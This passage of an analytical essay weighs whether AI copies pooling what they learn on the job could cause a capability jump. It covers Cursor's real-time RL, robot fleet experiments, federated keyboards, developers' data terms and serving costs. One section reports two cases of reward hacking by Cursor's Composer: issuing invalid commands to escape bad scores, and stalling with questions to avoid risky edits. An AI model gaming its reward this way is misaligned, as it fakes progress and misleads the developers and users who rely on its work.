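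The accept rate is also an imperfect measure. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first designed its rival product, Copilot, to get the highest acceptance rate possible, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many of the suggested characters users keep. Cursor's model makes fewer suggestions, and its scoring considers their length, so it may avoid the worst of this problem. But Cursor took the measurements itself and published only these two figures.

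*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into scores and updates all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor already trains Composer in simulated programming environments, but it finds users much harder to simulate than computers, and learning from real sessions avoids having to simulate them.

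Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on its users. With the improved model, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and users waited 10.3% less time for a response. These are modest gains for a system that can learn from billions of tokens several times a day. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many updates produced these gains, so we can't work out the gain per update or whether it was shrinking. They report that the scores are noisy and that training needs large batches to make any progress.

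User feedback is only one reason Composer has improved. Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, the model has to rebuild a feature that was removed from working software, and automatic tests check the result. Comparing one release with the next therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from users.

Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the job better. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the scoring. Without the second change,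 Composer would have ended up making far fewer edits.

With pooled learning, a trick that is rewarded in one copy can reach every user at the next update. Cursor argues that users make such tricks easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will complain. This is reasonable for programmers, who soon find out if their code doesn't run, but less reassuring for tax advice, where a client may be happy with a bad answer until the tax office contacts them.

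### Robots with a shared model

Robot fleets offer better measurements, because researchers can count successes and change the number of robots. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, builds models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *π∗0.6*, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained one of these models on human demonstrations, the robots' own attempts and human corrections made during those attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots more than doubled their successes per hour and roughly halved their failure rate. The tasks included folding laundry in real homes and making espresso.

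Physical Intelligence has also published an account from a partner that uses its models to pack online orders. The partner saw speed and reliability improve significantly with each new generation. These step improvements followed the release schedule, though, and a new generation can bring design changes as well as more data.

*SOP* (2026) tested whether more robots make learning faster. After 180 minutes of training, the success rate was 80.5% with one robot and 92.5% with four. The time needed to reach 80% fell roughly in proportion to the number of robots, as Drexler's arithmetic predicts. However, four robots is a very small fleet.

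Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, came closer to Patel's idea by training one model on eight tasks. Four involved restocking grocery shelves, freezers and coolers. The other four were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, which took three to five minutes each. Sixteen robots, made by the Chinese company AgiBot, worked for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours. They sent their attempts to a central computer, which distributed new weights after every 50 training steps. A person could take over when a robot needed help.

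| Model | All eight tasks | Four longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on demonstrations only | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Also trained on stored attempts | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Also trained during deployment | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The scores run from 0 to 1. For the shelf tasks, they are success rates. For the longer tasks, human judges scored each step, giving half marks for minor flaws or a single retry.

More than half of the improvement came from stored records, before the fleet began learning on the job. The four hours of deployment then removed more than half of the remaining shortfall. Scores rose or stayed the same on all eight tasks during deployment, so there was no visible interference. But Wang and colleagues didn't train a separate model for each task as a comparison, so we can't tell whether there was transfer between tasks, such as practice at brewing tea helping the robots make juice, or whether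 each task improved only through its own practice.

The largest of these experiments used 96 AgiBot robots. Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, began with models that had already learned from human demonstrations and corrections. After that, the robots learned only from their own attempts, although people still recorded whether each attempt had succeeded and put the objects back in place. The training worked as follows:

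1. When a robot failed, the program took up to three seconds of what it had seen and how it had been positioned shortly before the end of the attempt.
2. It searched the successful attempts of the whole fleet for the ten most similar stretches.
3. It trained the shared model more often on what the successful robots had done there.
4. The updated model went back to the fleet.

The table gives success rates in percent. The researchers tested each model 120 times, on two robots that hadn't supplied any of its training data.

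| Task | Before | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3 | – | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | – | – | – |
| Folding a T-shirt | 85.8 | – | 83.3 | 94.2 | 98.3 | – | – | – |
| Plugging in a charger | 60.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | – | – | – |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7 | – | – | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 | – | – |
| Packing a phone | 79.2 | – | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

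In every row, the smallest fleet finished below the starting point, though for flowers and T-shirts the drop is small enough to be chance. The researchers suspect that small fleets had too few successes to cover all the ways of failing. In phone packing, performance fell with eight robots and improved greatly with 32. With the charger, going from two robots to four raised success from 40% to 90%. These results bear on the idea of a jump because pooled learning can do harm until a fleet reaches a threshold size and then help a great deal. In these tasks, though, the threshold was between two and 16 robots, which a company deploying thousands of copies would pass almost immediately.

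Above the threshold, how fast returns diminish depends on the measure. In phone packing, going from four robots to eight raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, while going from 64 to 96 raised it by only 3.3. But the failure rate fell from 49.2% with four robots to 1.7% with 96, a factor of about 30 for 24 times as many robots. That gives an exponent of about 1 in the previous section's power law, much steeper than the 0.37 estimated for language-model training. The improvement from 64 robots to 96 could be chance, since it reflects a drop from only six failures to two. Without it, the exponent is about 0.8. An office job probably has far more rare situations than phone packing, and so a flatter curve.

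Fleet size and amount of experience also grew together, because every robot collected data for the same length of time. So we can't tell from these results whether four robots would have done as well as 96 if they had worked 24 times as long. An earlier stage of the same project suggests that variety matters apart from the amount of experience. When the model learned from human corrections on one robot, its success at assembling a stool fell from 63.3% to 1.7% on the two test robots, even though all the robots were of the same type. With corrections on four robots, success rose to 80.0%. Yu and colleagues think the first model may have adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. With 16 robots, success fell back to 63.3%, perhaps because there were too few people to supervise them all properly.

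The choice of training data mattered as much as having enough of it. In a phone-packing test with 16 robots, the researchers switched off the search for relevant successes and trained on all of them equally. The success rate was 64.2%, compared with 86.7% for the full method and 79.2% for the model both versions started from. Agents in the Minecraft experiment had a similar problem with unedited lessons. More frequent updates didn't always help either. Sending out new weights every 500 training steps worked better than sending them every 1,500 or every 100.

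The 96-robot run collected 9,834 attempts in less than eight hours. A typical attempt at packing a phone produced 1.58 gigabytes of data, about as much as a text-only copy would log in a year, so the robots needed a dedicated high-speed link to the data centre. The robots also worked at very different speeds, and the researchers estimate that the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts if each update had waited for every robot to finish.

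Going from 79.2% to 98.3% within a working day is fast, but the robots became more reliable at a task they could already do about four times in five. Each of the five tasks also had its own model. Yu and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results don't show whether the improvement came steadily through the day or mostly within one hour.

### Phone keyboards

Since 2017, Google has been pooling what phones learn. Its keyboard app, Gboard, suggests the next word as people type, and Google trains the model behind it with federated averaging, so the text stays on the phones. *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (Hard, Rao and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version with 1.4 million weights, tiny by today's standards. About 1.5 million phones trained it on 600 million sentences over 3,000 rounds, which took four to five days.

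In tests on real users, the new model's first suggestion was the right word about 5.8% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the older, simpler model it replaced. But the same network also scored about 5.8% when Google trained it centrally on logged text, so nearly all of the gain came from using a better kind of model rather than from training it on a million and a half phones. Federated averaging did allow Google to get that gain without collecting what people typed, which is a considerable achievement.

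Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, report that Google had trained and released more than twenty such models with a protection that limits how much any one phone can change the weights and adds random noise, so that the finished model barely depends on any single person. This works well for a keyboard, where the useful lessons are words and phrases that many people type. It would work badly for Patel's consultants, because the protection hides lessons that only one copy has learned.

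### Sales forecasts and search results

Amazon's sales forecasts provide a direct test of whether experience with one thing helps with another. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018) examined the company's weekly forecasts of demand for its products. The forecasts became more accurate the longer Amazon had sold a product, with diminishing returns. With a few exceptions, having more products in a category made essentially no difference to accuracy.

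In the formula for shared and local knowledge, the shared part of the error may already have been close to zero, which would support Patel's suspicion that other firms' experience soon stops helping. Amazon's forecasts also improved over the years in ways that neither kind of data explained, and the researchers attribute this improvement to better models and technology. But forecasting sales is much simpler than doing a job. Amazon's kettle sales are little help in predicting next week's demand for toasters, whereas a copy that has learned to negotiate with one supplier may well negotiate better with the next.

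Search engines learn from which results people click. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found in *Complementarities in Learning from Data* that Yahoo's results for a given search term improved as more people searched for it. The results improved faster when Yahoo had longer histories of those people, a small example of how two kinds of data can each make the other more useful.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2022) compared Google with a small rival. The rival's results were about as good for popular searches, and the overall difference in quality came from rare ones. The researchers then varied how much user data the rival had while keeping its algorithm fixed, and confirmed that the data caused the difference. Hutter's model predicts this pattern.

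Old data seem to matter less. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) found little evidence that results got worse when search engines began deleting users' search records sooner. Because what people search for keeps changing, having many current users may help a search engine more than keeping long records of past searches. If the same is true of office work, some of what copies learn will go out of date, and pooled experience won't simply accumulate.

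### From quick feedback to slow

The systems here that learn fastest also get quick feedback on whether their output was right. A keyboard gets it when the user types the next word, and Tab gets it when the user accepts or ignores a suggestion. Composer usually gets it within an hour. For a phone-packing robot, it takes a few minutes, and a person has to look in the box. Many office jobs, like the strategy consultant's, offer nothing comparable, so the number of updates Cursor makes each day is a poor guide to how fast a model could learn those jobs.

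Cursor may soon provide some evidence on this point. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users responding only every few hours or less often. They think this feedback will be clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. If so, the longer wait might hurt learning less than the smaller number of updates suggests. The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. These could be more useful to each customer, but the shared version could learn less as a result.

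In the robot experiments, a single organisation also ran the training and decided what counted as success. The researchers could keep their tables, boxes and phones nearly identical and pay people to label thousands of attempts. Copies working for a thousand firms would face a thousand different standards for a good report, so their data would vary far more than the data in these experiments. A single scoring rule for all of them would also be harder to write than Cursor's, which Composer learned to get around.

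None of these cases includes a capability jump across many jobs. That is only weak evidence against one, since most of the systems were too narrow to produce it. The eight-task robot model was broader, but it learned for only four hours. The results make more believable his claims that copies working in parallel can improve a shared model within hours and that one model can learn several tasks at once without obvious damage. They offer much less support for the idea that experience in one job makes a model better at another.

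None of the studies provides any of the three measurements that would help most. The first is a record of performance over hundreds of updates with the learning method held fixed, which would show whether gains from deployment speed up or fade. The second compares many copies working briefly with a few working for longer, with the same total experience. The third compares one model that learns from many jobs with separate models that each learn from one. Cursor could probably make the first from records it already has, and AgiBot could use its robots for the other two.

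## Who would let their experience be pooled?

In the robot experiments, one organisation ran the machines and kept the recordings. An AI copy working at an accountancy firm learns from documents that belong to the firm or its clients, so the developer needs permission to use what it learns.

### What customers stand to lose

A manufacturer's pricing method may be valuable only because its rivals don't know it. Much of what a law firm's copies read is confidential to clients, and the firm can't waive that confidentiality on their behalf. A copy that does payroll reads salaries and sick notes. For its business products, Anthropic describes the customer as the "controller" of such data and itself as a "processor" that acts on the customer's instructions. These terms, from European data protection law, leave the customer responsible for deciding what may happen to its employees' details.

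Even a firm with no secrets may not want to train a competitor's assistant. Suppose an insurer spends two years correcting its AI copies until they settle claims well. If the developer merges what they learned into the shared model, every other insurer gets the same skill at the next update without doing that work. Pathways AI, a newsletter about AI and the economy, argues that large companies hold much of the valuable data that AI still lacks and have a strong incentive to hoard it. A model would learn the most from unpublished experience, which often stays unpublished because someone profits from keeping it private.

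### What the developers' terms allow

OpenAI may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated on 13 March 2026. OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business products, or from the API through which other companies' software uses its models, unless the organisation opts in.

Anthropic makes the same distinction between individual and commercial customers. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in effect since 8 October 2025, allow it to train on individuals' conversations unless they opt out. Even if they opt out, it may still use conversations that they rate or that its safety systems flag. Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content" under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026.

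A setting in the consumer Gemini app controls whether a person's chats help to improve Google's AI, according to Google's help pages in May 2026. For software developers, a 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* states that Google uses prompts and responses from the free service to improve its products and machine learning, but not those from the paid service. Google Cloud promises business customers that it won't train its own models on their data without permission.

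Organisations can choose to share. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes an opt-in scheme that covers only sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. When an organisation joins, everyone in it is included, and Anthropic tells them so. The organisation can leave at any time, but Anthropic keeps the data it has already received for up to two years. Customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic from keeping any data can't join.

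According to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?*, the company may also train on material that someone at a business customer submits by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. Patel's idea of letting a thumbs up release a week's lessons to every user would greatly extend this rule, and a cautious firm would probably switch the button off.

Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer may have a model trained on its own data as long as the training is solely for that customer's use. The standard contract therefore allows private forks but not merging them into a shared model. Federated averaging wouldn't be allowed either, because Anthropic would still be training a shared model on customers' content, even if the content never left the customers' offices. Passing written lessons from one customer to another would probably break the contract too, because Anthropic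 must treat customer content as confidential and may use it only to exercise its rights and carry out its obligations under the agreement.

Anthropic can change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. The current terms are good evidence of what business customers demand now, but weaker evidence of what they would accept if sharing got them a much better model.

### Could a developer buy the experience?

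*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, which the research group Forethought published on 8 September 2026, argues that many customers would eventually agree to some kind of deal. If the whole world cooperated, 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras, which would give AI about 300 years' worth of experience per job within four months.

The sum is correct, since 4,000 months is 333 years. But nobody in the group would have recorded more than four months, so the recordings might miss the annual accounts or the end of a lawsuit. The estimate also depends on how efficiently AI learns. If it needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person, those 333 years would teach it only what a person learns in four months. Forethought assumes that by then, automated AI research inside data centres will have produced AI that learns at least roughly as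 efficiently as people. It accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer to learn, because AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job.

Those screens would also show employers' and clients' information, so paying the 1,000 volunteers wouldn't be enough. Forethought considers refusal by organisations a bigger uncertainty than recording time. It describes "we will never train on your data" as the sales pitch that currently wins business customers.

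Its first answer is that a developer could pay a firm more for its secrets than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in the developer's own shares. This could be possible because a model trained on those secrets could create far more value across the economy than the firm could earn alone.

Paying firms to share what they know would work for some secrets but not others. Suppose a method of handling claims earns one insurer $10 million a year and would save 50 others $1 million a year each. A developer could collect up to $50 million a year from them and compensate the first insurer generously. But sharing a trading strategy that works only while nobody else uses it would destroy most of its value, so the developer couldn't collect enough to compensate its owner.

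Forethought also recognises that some executives would refuse because they want to run their own business, and others would hold out for more money. How much this hinders the developer depends on whether it can do without them. If ten firms know roughly the same things, the developer needs only one of them, and each firm has a reason to sell before the others do. If a lesson emerges only from all ten firms' records together, each firm can demand most of the gain.

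Diminishing returns make the bargain harder to strike as the pool grows. In the earlier example of shared and local knowledge, adding one more job to a pool of 1,000 would reduce the error by only about 0.01%. A developer would pay very little for that, while the firm supplying the job would have as much to lose from a leak as the first firm did. Pooling might stop well short of including everyone, though that would still be enough for learning shared knowledge.

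Forethought's second answer, which it finds more convincing, is for the developer to train a model on a company's data and agree that the model will work only for that company. Forethought concedes that these exclusive models would learn more slowly than a model trained on data pooled from many firms. A firm with ten copies gathers experience a thousandth as fast as 1,000 such firms combined.

Even an exclusive deal could fail. Companies may not trust the developer to keep its word, and employees may resist training their replacements. Laws might delay some uses of customer data, though Forethought doubts they would. Companies also often adopt new technology slowly. But Forethought thinks that once one company in a competitive industry has adopted AI, the others will find it very hard to avoid doing the same.

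That last argument is a good reason to expect firms to use AI that learns on the job, but a weaker reason to expect them to pool what it learns. An insurer that falls behind a rival with an exclusive model can buy an exclusive model of its own instead of joining a pool.

### Rewards for sharing, penalties for refusing

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel expects developers to press customers harder to let models train on their sessions. Developers may subsidise customers who agree, especially for sessions of difficult and economically important work, which he compares to Google giving away search. They may also refuse to supply their best models to companies that don't agree.

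The threat to withhold the improved model addresses a free-rider problem. If every customer receives the model, each does best by keeping its own experience private while using what the model learned from the others. Losing access if they refuse gives customers a reason to share. A simple form of the subsidy already exists, since Google lets people use its API for free in exchange for their data.

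But companies have turned down a better model over a much smaller demand. Pathways AI reports that most enterprises didn't use Fable, a more capable Anthropic model, because Anthropic kept their data for 30 days. It gives no figures, and it mentions other reasons large companies are slow to upgrade, including cost and lengthy approvals. Anthropic's terms let it designate certain models as "Covered Models" and retain and review their usage data for safety, even if the customer had negotiated zero retention. Developers can therefore attach data conditions to particular models, but a company that objects to having its data stored will object more strongly to having it used for training.

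Customers might find it harder to refuse a model that visibly improves at their own work than to refuse a new release. But threatening to withhold the model from customers who won't allow pooling works only if no rival offers a similar model without that condition. With four or five developers close in capability, one of them could win business by promising to keep customers' data private.

Patel also expects companies to worry about being locked in. A programmer today can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. Once a model has spent months learning how a company works, switching would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one. Written notes avoid much of this. Pathways AI points out that a company can use the same notes with models from several developers, but would have to pay each developer separately to train the lessons into weights. If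 notes work well enough, many companies may choose them and prevent the developer from accessing either the weights or the experience.

### What a private fork costs

A company that wants its lessons in the weights but won't share them needs its own fork of the model. Running one can be expensive because the fork's weights serve only that company's requests. A chip has to fetch the weights from memory to produce each token, and developers normally spread the cost of each fetch across thousands of requests from many users.

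Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, runs efficiently only when it handles more than 2,400 requests at a time. He thinks serving a lone user with a private set of weights might cost at least 100 times as much per token.

A rough calculation supports him. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes. At eight bits, a weight takes up one byte, and using it for one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The chip could therefore use a weight for about 300 tokens in the time it takes to fetch it. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so it needs a correspondingly larger batch to keep the chip busy:

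efficient batch ≈ 300 × 671/37 ≈ 5,400

This is about twice Patel's figure, which he gave as a minimum. For a lone user, the chip fetches 37 billion weights per token and uses each once instead of 300 times, so the cost is about 300 times the minimum. For a small company running 100 requests at once, the cost per token is still about 50 times the minimum, because together the requests use nearly all 671 billion weights.

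These figures apply to short contexts. With a long context, the chip must also read the model's working memory of that context, which belongs to a single request. For DeepSeek V3, this memory takes up about 70 kilobytes per token of context, or seven gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. The chip must read those seven gigabytes for every new token even when users share the model, so the lone user's penalty falls from about 300-fold to sixfold.

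This also allows a rough comparison of notes and forks, counting only memory reads. A lone user of the shared model with 100,000 tokens of notes needs about seven gigabytes per new token, while a private fork without notes needs 37. The fork reads less memory per token once the company has about 90 requests running at a time, which a large bank could easily have but a village solicitor could not.

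Routing can use small add-ons called adapters instead of full forks, which would make a lone user much cheaper to serve. A table of 7,000 by 7,000 has 49 million weights. A common kind of adapter leaves them unchanged and adds a correction made by multiplying two thin tables, one 7,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 7,000. Together these have 224,000 weights, less than half a percent of the original. The chip can then process thousands of customers' requests with the same main weights and add each customer's correction separately. With adapters of this size throughout the model, a lone user would cost perhaps two or three times the minimum instead of 300 times.

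Patel acknowledges that his argument depends on company knowledge needing full weight updates instead of fitting into adapters. An adapter half a percent the size of DeepSeek V3 would still have more than three billion weights, so size may not be the limit. However, it could change each table in only 16 independent ways, and it isn't clear that what a model learns from months of varied work would fit. Forks and adapters are also each made for one base model, so when the developer releases a new model, it must usually train them again from the customer's records.

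If adapters work well, customers will have little financial reason to join a shared pool. If they don't, small customers will have to choose between notes and the shared model, while large companies can afford forks. Patel concludes that the economics of personalised weights strongly favour big organisations. These are also the customers whose experience a developer would most want.

### Where pooling could begin

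Developers could most easily start by pooling individual users' experience. They already have permission to train on many of these users' conversations, few individuals will negotiate terms, and private forks are most expensive for a lone user. Pathways AI suggests giving each consumer an agent that learns continually, if there is enough computing power, and repeatedly merging the agents' weights. Some of this experience would come from real work, because self-employed bookkeepers and translators also use personal accounts. But malicious users could join the pool too.

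Programming is another early candidate, since Cursor already trains on users' sessions and Anthropic's opt-in scheme covers programming too. Companies may also agree to share how their copies handle browsers, spreadsheets and other common software, because few firms get their advantage from being slightly better at using them.

A single company can pool its own copies' experience without asking its competitors. But a merged model might reveal to the sales department something it learned in personnel, so Pathways AI expects separate forks for teams and departments. It also describes holding companies that buy many businesses, require employees to record their work and train agents on the combined data. Such a company could pool experience across industries because it owns all the firms, although client confidentiality would still limit what it could use. The newsletter also suggests, as speculation,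 that companies might sell one another trained models or access to the lessons in them.

Law, medicine, banking and defence would probably keep their copies' learning separate for longest, along with trading and other work where a method loses its value once rivals have it. Adding noise, as Google does when it trains its phone keyboard, could help somewhat by hiding what only one firm knows while preserving what many have learned. But it is far harder to hide one firm's methods among 5,000 law firms than one person's typing among a million phones, because the same protection would make the noise in the average 200 times as large. A law firm's copies might therefore learn to use spreadsheets from everyone's experience, but learn litigation mainly from the firm's own cases.

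## Would the gain arrive as a jump or gradually?

Law firms and banks may keep what their copies learn private for years. But a pool of individual users and programmers could be very large on the day it opens, so the gain could still come quickly even if contracts with firms take years. The timing also depends on how well the first working method performs and how much experience has already accumulated by then.

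### A step, a steeper trend or accelerating growth

Pooled learning could raise capability once and leave the pace of progress unchanged. It could also permanently increase that pace. Or progress could keep speeding up, as people give a better model more work and it learns more from that work and improves again.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. On this index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards.

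Suppose, as an illustration, that users get each improvement four months after a model has learned it. Patel gives an example of such a gap in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*: Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If pooled learning removed the delay, users would gain

15 × 4/12 = 5 points

That is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released four months later. Removing the delay would give users this gain only once, and it would not improve the best model inside the company.

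The table compares the points gained since pooled learning began under this step, under a trend that steepens to 20 points a year, and under one that starts at 15 points a year and speeds up by half every year.

| Pattern | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooled learning | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| One step | 5 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Steeper trend | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
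| Accelerating growth | 0 | 18 | 46 | 88 |

After one year, the step and the steeper trend have brought the same gain, and accelerating growth has brought a smaller one. A 5-point step would also be hard to detect. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, the leading model of April 2026, runs from 159 to 165. A step would have to be several times larger to count as a capability jump.

Whether growth accelerates can depend on the scale used to measure it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also uses the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. If the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, it reaches eight hours after one year and 64 after two. It gains eight times as many hours in the second year as in the first, although it doubles three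 times in each. Epoch uses the logarithm of the horizon, which counts doublings, because progress on that scale is roughly a straight line.

The index could also miss the gain altogether. Benchmarks use the same questions for every model, so a copy that has learned how one hospital schedules its nurses may score no higher than before.

### What happened with reasoning models

The nearest precedent is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Before September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index was 130. OpenAI's o1-mini then reached 136.6, and the full o1 reached 142.7 in December. The leading score rose by almost 13 points in six months, compared with the 4 points expected at the earlier pace of 8 a year.

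After the burst, the next 7 points, from o1 to GPT-5, took almost eight months. Epoch finds that the leading score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A new training method therefore seems to have produced a moderate step followed by a steeper trend, with no runaway growth. We can't credit reasoning with all of the faster pace, because Epoch dates it from April 2024, five months before o1-mini came out.

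*Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel's first essay, argues instead that continual learning doesn't matter for AI's current path, and that solving it will eventually produce a new type of AI. If so, the existing trend could continue while a separate line of models starts alongside it, perhaps with lower scores at first.

### Experience that is already waiting

A developer with a working method of pooled learning could switch it on for every customer who had already given permission, whereas a new search engine has to attract users before it can learn from them. The developer might also have stored records of those customers' earlier sessions. If it had two years of usable records and could train on them within a month, the model would take in 24 months of experience in that month and one month's worth in each month after that.

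Learning from stored records would tend to produce a jump, while a steady flow of new sessions would at most raise the rate of improvement. That rate would keep rising only if the improved model brought in more users or harder work.

However, the store may contain less new, useful data than its size suggests. Developers already train on many individuals' conversations, and most business contracts forbid training on business conversations. Old sessions also show what an older model did, often without showing whether the client was happy with the result.

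Diminishing returns make runaway improvement less likely but an early rise more likely. If every doubling of experience brings the same gain, a model that starts with one day's worth of experience improves much more in its first year than in its second, because its experience doubles more than eight times in the first year and only once in the second. The rise is much flatter for a model that already learned most of the job in its original training.

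*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, gives a different reason to expect a jump. An overhang exists when all the parts of a new ability are available but nobody has connected them. Models already have two kinds of memory that exceed any person's. The knowledge in their weights lets the best ones score above 90% on graduate-level science questions, where experts with doctorates score around 70%, and their context can hold a 300-page book. The two aren't connected, and the essay argues that connecting them could produce a "step change" in general capability.

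The essay cites two designs from Google researchers as evidence that this may be close. Titans adds a memory network whose weights keep changing while the model is in use. The program adjusts those weights to store surprising inputs, meaning those that call for a large correction, and older material gradually fades. Hope, from the same team, updates some parts of the network often and others rarely, so new information can settle into the slower parts. After further training, a version of Hope reportedly answered more than 90% of questions correctly when the relevant facts were scattered through ten million tokens.

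These experiments are small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest full Hope model had 1.3 billion, although the team also added some of Hope's parts to a Llama model with eight billion. One reader of the essay thinks the bigger obstacle is training data. Books and documents seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and improving, so a model trained on them gets little practice at learning.

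Giving each user private weights is also expensive, so according to the essay, the first uses will probably be those where the developer can calculate updates offline and share them among many users. That would be a form of pooled learning, but customers would experience it as more frequent new versions.

The parts of an invention can also exist for a long time before anyone combines them. In a Dwarkesh Podcast essay (2025), Patel notes that the training method behind reasoning models looks simple in retrospect, yet about two years passed between GPT-4 and o1. The overhang essay gives two different predictions. It describes a step change, but it also compares continual learning to reinforcement learning, which made METR's time horizons double faster.

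### Usefulness can jump when capability doesn't

In the same June 2025 essay, Patel predicted a "huge discontinuity in the value of the models". Value can rise abruptly even when skill improves smoothly. Suppose a job involves a hundred small decisions a day, and a single mistake means a person has to go over the day's work. A copy that gets each decision right 99% of the time would get through 37% of days without a mistake. At 99.9%, that rises to 90% of days, a much bigger change for the employer than benchmark scores would show.

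Zvi Mowshowitz describes the same thing from the user's side. He writes that once the technology is ready and he has figured out how to make AI do something, "that's it, it's done".

If usefulness jumped, experience might soon jump too, because firms would put more copies to work. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that companies would adopt AI workers much more easily than they hire people. A new copy could read a firm's messages and files within minutes, and a firm that had vetted one copy would know what to expect from the next.

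Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, expects firms to take longer. In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, an interview Patel published in November 2025, he said that economic growth from the Industrial Revolution appeared only after about 70 years, and he thought AI might compress such a change into 20 or 25. Firms have to reorganise work, and he warned against underestimating how hard that is for a large company. Patel's argument applies best to a copy that can replace an employee without any reorganisation, which the partial versions he expects first couldn't do.

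### Partial versions and daily updates

By December 2025, Patel was comparing continual learning to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context. Researchers saw with GPT-3 in 2020 how powerful this ability could be, and they have been improving it since. Patel thought laboratories would probably release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and that it would be real progress. He thought human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years after that.

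In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), continual learning also arrives in stages, but much sooner. The fictional leading company updates its models frequently from late 2025. By January 2027 it updates the weights of its Agent-2 model every day, using data generated by the previous day's version. Most of the data comes from artificial examples, recordings of people paid to solve long tasks, and practice at games, coding and research, rather than from customers. The company also does not release Agent-2. The scenario therefore describes continuous training more than pooled learning from deployment.

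Kokotajlo later mentioned the weekly and then daily training runs on job data in his reply to Patel's first essay. In a comment on the December essay, he said he still expected continual learning to arrive in stages but thought it would take longer than in the scenario.

More frequent updates tend to make progress more gradual. If a company's model improves by 15 points a year, each update adds 5 points when updates come every four months, about 0.3 when they come weekly, and about 0.04 when they come daily. Switching from four-month to daily updates would also give users a small one-time gain of about 2.5 points, because a model updated every four months is on average two months old when they use it.

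How much a partial version adds also depends on the kind of learning it allows. Pre-training gives a model broad but fairly shallow competence. Reinforcement learning can give it deep skill, as in competition mathematics, but mostly in fields where developers have prepared suitable practice tasks. Early learning on the job might be shallow, with a copy picking up the names of a firm's customers, its file formats and its house style without getting better at hard problems. That could be worth a great deal of money and put many people out of work, even if the hardest things a model can do stayed much the same.

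A jump in capability would probably require copies to notice which difficult skills they lacked and practise them without an engineer setting the exercises. But the line between a jump and gradual improvement isn't sharp, because a copy that remembers what it tried last week can take on longer projects, and some of those are hard mainly because of their length.

### Would the first company pull away?

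Whether one company would get the jump to itself is a separate question. In the November interview, Patel put his argument about pooled learning to Nadella and asked what would happen to Microsoft if another company had such a model. Nadella answered that if a single model were the most widely deployed in the world, saw all the data and learned continuously, "that's game set match and you shut shop".

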